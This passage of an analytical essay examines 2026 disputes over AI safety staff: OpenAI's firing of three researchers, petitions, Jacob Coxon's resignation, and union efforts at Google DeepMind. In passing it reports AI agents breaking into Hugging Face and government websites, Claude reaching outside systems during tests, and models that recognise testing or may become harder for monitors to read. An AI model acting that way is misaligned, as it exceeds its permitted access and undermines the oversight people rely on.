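The letter first asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give assessors much less access. OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, so the researchers' worst fear, that it would end its work with METR, was mistaken. The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out, but Altman had made the promise on 12 September, before the firings, and there is no sign that he intended to break it.

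Second, the researchers asked OpenAI and other leading companies not to go ahead with developments that make their models harder to monitor. OpenAI agreed that keeping advanced models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. This is much weaker than what they asked for, because a company can support an industry-wide commitment for years without limiting what it builds in the meantime. At the end of October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the Hugging Face incident. Such monitors will be less useful if future models stop reasoning in a form that the monitors can read.

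Third, the researchers asked the company to reaffirm publicly that employees may raise concerns inside and outside OpenAI, and to explain how they may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI partly did so, praising the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" and repeating that it does not punish people for raising concerns. But it does not appear to have published any rules on outside contacts. Its agreement with Apollo Research limits which employees Apollo may talk to without involving OpenAI. This limit is clearer than a custom but considerably stricter than the culture the researchers were defending.

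On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer. Lawmakers from the minority party can embarrass a company with such questions but generally can't force it to reply.

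None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by early December, and they might find it hard to win if they did. California's retaliation laws protect reports to officials and to certain colleagues, so conversations with METR or Redwood would probably not be protected. Concerns they had raised with their managers might be, but they would have to show that these contributed to the dismissals. A lawsuit could at least make OpenAI hand over the results of its investigation, unless their contracts send disputes to private arbitration.

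### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two were supposed to have leaked.

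Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had sent a brainstorming document about safety and security to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first checked it for sensitive information, and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a passage about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

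He believed the real reason was a memo he had sent to board members, warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said the company had formally warned him for sending it and later told him the memo was a major reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni in 2026 each said in his defence that he had removed the sensitive parts and followed a custom his colleagues shared. After the first case, safety staff had good reason to ask for written permission before sending a document outside OpenAI, and the company had good reason to tell them exactly what they could send. The researchers' letter contains no indication that the company did so.

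In the second dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to the launch of an "adult mode" and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied that the events were connected and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. A written rule would hardly have helped, since nobody disputes that companies may fire people for discrimination. OpenAI and the executive disagree about whether she did it, and the evidence is private.

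### Judging a motive from outside

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Three disputed episodes in under three years look suspicious together, but they are less informative than they seem because raising objections is part of safety staff's job.

If an executive objects to a risky launch every two months, any dismissal will come within two months of her latest objection, and on average one month after it, whatever the company's reason for firing her. The timing would be much stronger evidence of retaliation if an engineer had complained once in five years and lost his job the following week.

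Evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing would be more useful. Suppose it searched the records of 200 employees and found that 20 had discussed unreleased models with outsiders in disappearing messages. If it fired all 20, including salespeople and engineers who had never criticised anyone, its explanation would be fairly convincing. If it fired three who had pressed managers about safety and only warned the other 17, retaliation would look much more likely, though the three might still have revealed more than the others.

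OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish this, since describing the leaked information could reveal it to competitors, and former employees might sue over a detailed public accusation. But neither reason prevents it from showing the evidence to someone independent. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee could review the file and announce whether the company had treated these three as it treated everyone else. Critics who doubt the committee's independence might not believe its answer, but the public would have more information than it has now.

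Managers can also have mixed motives for a dismissal, such as anger about a breach and relief at losing a persistent critic. In that case, one test is whether they would have fired an equally careless employee who had never caused them trouble.

### Signs of a chilling effect

The researchers' letter says the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals. Colleagues who can't find out what someone did wrong may avoid anything that might resemble it, including conversations the company would have allowed. Safety staff may therefore become cautious even without a policy of retaliation, just as employees can be made to obey a non-compete clause without anyone being sued.

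So far the evidence comes mostly from people who have left. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He blamed the growing influence of OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff. Former employees know the company well, but after leaving they can't easily observe how people there behave, and those who resigned or were dismissed may expect the worst.

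There is some evidence of how openly people spoke beforehand. Casar's letter, citing the New York Times, reports that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Those employees were willing to speak, although it didn't change the decision. If people in the same position now say nothing, that would be a chilling effect, but outsiders would probably not hear of it unless something went wrong.

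OpenAI could check its own records for signs that the firings made safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Suppose staff submitted 60 written concerns in the three months before the firings and 25 in the three months after. Fear might explain the drop, but so might the pause Constantin describes in training and testing the company's most capable models, which would leave staff less to worry about. The pause would be a poorer explanation if concerns about products it didn't affect also fell, say from 20 to 10. A jump in the share of anonymous reports, for example from 10% to 50%, would point more directly to fear.

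OpenAI should already have some of this information from the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. But many concerns never reach such a channel because people raise them in a meeting or in a message to a colleague. The outside assessors could fill some of that gap by asking employees in an anonymous survey whether they had recently decided not to mention a risk, and why. They could also ask whether employees knew what they were allowed to tell METR.

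OpenAI may want its employees to be somewhat more cautious. If they stop sending model designs to friends at other organisations, the public loses nothing it needs. A survey would therefore need separate questions about sharing technical secrets and raising warnings. If staff had become more careful with secrets but still raised warnings, that would support OpenAI's account of its culture, whatever the truth about the three dismissals.

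## Resignations, petitions and unions

OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers and carry on, but no AI company could easily replace several hundred people at once. Employees who act together therefore have leverage that their individual contracts don't give them. They have tried to use it several times since 2018, with very different results.

### Google and the Pentagon, 2018 and 2026

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. Kate Andrias, a law professor, recalls in her New York Times essay *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (2026) that employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. In June 2018 Google announced it would let the contract lapse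 the following year. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms.

Andrias says the campaign worked, and it did change Google's behavior. But it did not stop Project Maven, because the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. Google's new principles were also only a public promise, and the company removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

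In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, although more than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing such work.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after trying to change the terms of a Google deal from inside the company. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which he says experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nobody acted on it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign the deal, and Turner says they largely ignored his warnings that it would. By his account, the final deal did not restrict autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and was even weaker than OpenAI's.

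| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 |
| Approximate share of Alphabet's workforce | 5% | 0.3% |
| What employees wanted | An end to an existing contract | No classified military work |
| What Google did | Let the contract lapse | Signed the deal |

The difference in numbers probably mattered, but a petition's size depends partly on how long it circulates and how many people see it. Google also had more to lose by giving in the second time. Its part of Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although staff predicted much more in internal emails, and the company could finish the work and leave quietly. By 2026 the Pentagon was a much more important customer for AI. Lovely recounts that it had fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use and that OpenAI had stepped in. Google's managers could expect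 refusing to annoy the government and hand the business to a competitor, without keeping AI out of the military.

Protesting had also become riskier. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. An employee deciding whether to sign a letter in 2026 would have remembered the firings, even though signing is much milder than occupying an office.

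The results of the two protests seem to have depended more on how much Google would lose by agreeing than on how scarce the researchers' skills were. AI researchers were far more sought after in 2026 than in 2018, but the later protest did no better.

### The November 2023 letter

OpenAI's employees were much more successful in November 2023, when they threatened in a letter to follow Sam Altman to a new Microsoft unit unless the board reinstated him. The board had dismissed him on a Friday, and by Monday most of the staff had signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. The next day, the board agreed to reinstate him.

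The employees' contracts gave them no say in who ran OpenAI, but their threat to move to Microsoft was believable. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, and California does not enforce non-competes, so they could have started almost immediately. DeepMind researchers bound by non-competes could not threaten to move together so easily. Being free of non-competes may therefore have given OpenAI's staff more power than any right they could have negotiated.

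The employees who signed the letter calling for Altman's return also had money at stake, because his dismissal put the planned share sale in doubt. Suppose an engineer planned to sell units for $2 million, and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned and a 20% chance if he didn't. His return would raise her expected proceeds from the sale by $1.4 million. Her own signature would hardly change the odds, but she would have good reason to want the letter to succeed and little to fear from signing alongside more than 700 colleagues.

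This makes the letter a poor measure of what employees thought of the board's reasons. Some signatories admired Altman or feared that the company would collapse. Business Insider later reported that many did not want to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. The share sale went ahead in early 2024.

Staff making a mass threat over safety would usually have the opposite incentive. If they stopped a profitable but dangerous model by refusing to work on it, their own shares would probably lose value, at least for a while. They would also have to agree on which model was too dangerous, which is harder to judge than whether Altman had returned to OpenAI. No comparable proportion of a leading AI company's staff is known to have threatened to leave over the safety of a release.

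### Coxon's warning and the terms that bound him

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly gave a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade.

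Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following day. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and that he had been there for four. He gave up the shares he would have earned by staying two more months. His sacrifice differed from Kokotajlo's at OpenAI because he had no vested equity for Anthropic to cancel. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

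He still held shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. OpenAI's old exit papers would have put those shares at risk. Since he started at Anthropic around May 2026, he probably left OpenAI long after it had dropped that threat. The change may have made his decision easier, though he has not said so.

Neither Coxon nor Anthropic has said publicly what confidentiality terms he signed, or whether he signed a non-disparagement clause. He almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, but a non-disparagement clause is less likely, given Anthropic's 2024 promise about them.

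Confidentiality would have done little to prevent this warning, because Coxon gave his opinion of the race and described, in general terms, models that know when people are testing them. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors but feared that competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners. His warning reached a very large audience, but it did not identify a specific violation that a regulator could investigate.

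Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon agreed to testify on 5 October at a New York City Council hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was considering a bill that would give whistleblowers who reported a violation by an AI company part of any penalty recovered from it. Such a reward could help people who know of lawbreaking, but Coxon would have received nothing for his warning because he did not allege that anyone had broken the law.

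### A petition that executives signed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues.

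Unlike the Maven letter, this petition had support from managers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic officially endorsed the petition, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

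Executives could support the petition partly because it asked for the means to slow every company down if necessary, rather than for any company to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that going slower would give people time to make AI go well, but that no company was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing a mechanism for slowing down without waiting for the government.

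Many executives signed the petition, so an ordinary employee took little risk by signing it too. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many employees would have defied their employers. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. But the petition let worried employees see how many colleagues agreed with them, which could make a later, riskier protest easier to organise.

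### September 2026, by date

The companies went further in September. The dates come mainly from Lau and colleagues and from news reports published at the time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials |
| 6 or 7 September | Pachocki calls for companies to slow down voluntarily |
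| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth case in which Claude reached outside systems during a test |
| By 11 September | Altman tells staff that OpenAI may change its pace |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down, and Altman agrees |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns |
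| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six companies sign a safety accord |

The events listed below Coxon's post in the table did not necessarily result from it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors the day after the post, but the legislature had passed them before Coxon said anything. Other decisions may also have been well under way by then.

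OpenAI's leaders had been moving toward slowing AI development since at least July. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The morning after Coxon's post, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. At a meeting that same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other labs, some of which might refuse, according to *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界. The article also reports that OpenAI had already slowed some models and paused some internal training for safety reasons.

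Security incidents probably best explain the pause on 25 September. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and news that they had also accessed US government websites came out on the day of the pause. A company has strong reasons to stop training after such incidents, whether or not anyone resigns. Coxon cited the recent incidents as evidence of the danger, so they may have contributed to both his resignation and the companies' decisions.

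Companies faced conflicting political and financial pressures. Florida was trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. President Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" but then signed the accord at the end of the month. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to list their shares. The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic believed what Coxon and Hubinger said, it should disclose the risk in its listing documents. Anthropic later included a warning about existential risks, but its lawyers would probably have wanted one anyway.

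A leading company may also hope that its competitors will slow down with it, since it would lose less ground that way than by stopping alone. On 19 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke competition law. This legal risk is one reason for employees to ask for a government-backed scheme, as the petition did, instead of a private agreement between companies.

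Coxon most plausibly affected the timing of Amodei's essay and the size of its audience. Amodei published it four days after the post, while journalists and members of Congress were still asking about the post. But he had signed the July petition and might have written much the same essay later that autumn. Showing that Coxon changed the decision would require drafts or messages from before 8 September, or an executive's account of the original plan.

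Google is a rough comparison. Its employees had also signed the petition, and one of the two researchers who publicly voiced concerns on 10 September had recently left Google DeepMind. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no commitment like those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Petitions and resignations therefore did not have the same result at every company. OpenAI and Anthropic differed from Google in having more worried leaders and several recent incidents to explain.

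Employees may also influence executives slowly, through years of argument, and no single resignation would show this. As an example of researchers' influence, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans for a further $25 million in political spending. As in other such cases, managers may have had more than one reason for the decision.

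### What the pledges changed

Amodei's call for a slower pace is hard to check. In the same essay, he promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access, which is easier to check. Altman matched that promise, and both companies had begun to keep it by the end of November.

It is less clear that either company slowed down for long. OpenAI's pause and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra were concrete and expensive steps. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled could easily miss a slowdown that began in mid-September, because it covers a trend over many months. But it does show that Anthropic could have slowed somewhat and still be moving much faster than before.

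Congress did not make the pledges binding. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting senators from both parties, including Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, behind a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. His post may have helped to produce that bill, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and the month ended with a voluntary accord and no new federal law.

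The accord commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. It resembles some of what safety researchers had been requesting for years, but the researchers are not parties to it, so they cannot enforce it.

### The union at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in London want Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, which would then negotiate for them as a group. In early May 2026, after a vote that employees had organised, the unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them voluntarily or agree to mediated talks.

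The staff had three main demands about their work:

- that Google restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms;
- that it create an independent body to oversee ethics;
- that each employee have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google questioned whether the unions had shown enough support. A spokesperson said in Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* that there had been "no vote to unionise" at that stage. That could be true even if supporters had voted among themselves, because such a vote is not a formal ballot of the workforce.

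On 19 May DeepMind's leaders rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to continue talking through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. The two sides then had 20 working days for talks and could agree to extend that period, according to Muvija M (2026) in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*. If the talks failed, the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can require an employer to recognise a union.

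The unions applied to the committee on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in Wired, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had sent the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as an administrative exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees who wanted a union and those who didn't.

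Google had meanwhile been more accommodating towards another union, Prospect. A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and in early November Google agreed to let Prospect recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The agreement does not oblige Google to negotiate with the union.

By 1 December DeepMind's staff expected a union ballot soon, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organisers. It puts the group at 1,200 people. The unions will win if more people vote for them than against, but the organisers hope that over half of the staff will vote. If 250 people voted yes and 200 voted no, the unions would win, but Google would know that only about a fifth of the group had voted for them.

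### Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori helped with the union effort before she resigned from DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that could route electricity more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus. The day after Google announced the classified Pentagon deal in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday.

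In her resignation letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to benefit society overall. She told Steinhorn that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated systems that could kill people within seconds. She also made public the lifelong non-disparagement clause in the company's employment contracts.

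Her resignation seems to have affected that clause more than the military work. Steinhorn reports that Google was considering changing existing contracts as a result of her campaign, which would go further than its earlier change for new hires. Employees also thought the bad publicity had made managers more cautious with the union. There is no sign that Google reconsidered the Pentagon deal. It would lose an important customer by leaving the deal, but almost nothing by dropping the clause.

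Liguori gave up her say inside the company when she left, but she thinks the people who remain have considerable power. She told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that the companies could not withstand strikes, although she did not think a strike was close. She may be too optimistic about how quickly a strike would hurt the companies. Existing models could probably run for some time without their researchers, and Google could ask staff in California to cover urgent work. A long strike could delay new models, which matters a great deal when competitors release their own every few months.

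### What a recognised union could enforce

According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's managers argue that a recognised union could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which projects employees work on. Their legal argument is fairly strong. When the Central Arbitration Committee forces an employer to recognise a union, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides may agree to cover other subjects, but the union can't force the employer to do so. Winning the ballot would therefore not by itself give DeepMind's staff an ethics body or a right to refuse military work.

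It would still give the union some rights that an individual researcher lacks. Google can decline a researcher's request for a meeting about her pay. But if Google and a recognised union can't agree on how to negotiate, the committee can set a procedure, and a court can order Google to follow it. Google would have to meet the union and consider its proposals, although it could reject all of them. It would also have to share information the union needed to bargain on those subjects.

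Union recognition would make it harder for Google to buy off influential people one at a time. In *Kostal v Dunkley* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled against a manufacturer that had sent pay offers directly to its workers before finishing the agreed bargaining process with their union, and the workers were entitled to compensation. An AI lab with a recognised union would face a similar risk if it tried to end a pay dispute with private offers. The rule would not stop the lab from promoting someone or making her an offer for ordinary business reasons.

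If Google did agree to a right of refusal, the wording would affect whether employees could enforce it. British law normally presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not legally binding, but its terms can become part of each employee's contract, and the employee can then enforce them. The extra pay in the Tesco case came from an agreement with the shop workers' union, which helped to win the court order protecting that pay.

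For example, the agreement might let a researcher refuse to adapt a model for choosing military targets, and require Google to find her other work within 30 days at the same pay. If her manager then cut her pay, she could sue with the help of the union's lawyers and money. DeepMind's founders had no such outside support when they tried to hold Google to its promises about an ethics board. The union would also remain after the people who negotiated the agreement had left.

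A right to refuse work on grounds of conscience would protect employees more reliably than it would stop a project, because it would constrain the company only if a large share of the specialists used it. Suppose 40 people at DeepMind have the skills for a military project that needs 20. Google could still staff the project if 15 refused, but if 30 refused, it would have only ten people left and would have to delay the project, hire more people or move it to another country.

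The staff could also strike for these terms, even without union recognition. British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if it holds a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse certain tasks would have a reasonable chance of qualifying for this protection. A strike simply to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would be much riskier, because a court might decide that it was mainly a political protest and order the union to call it off.
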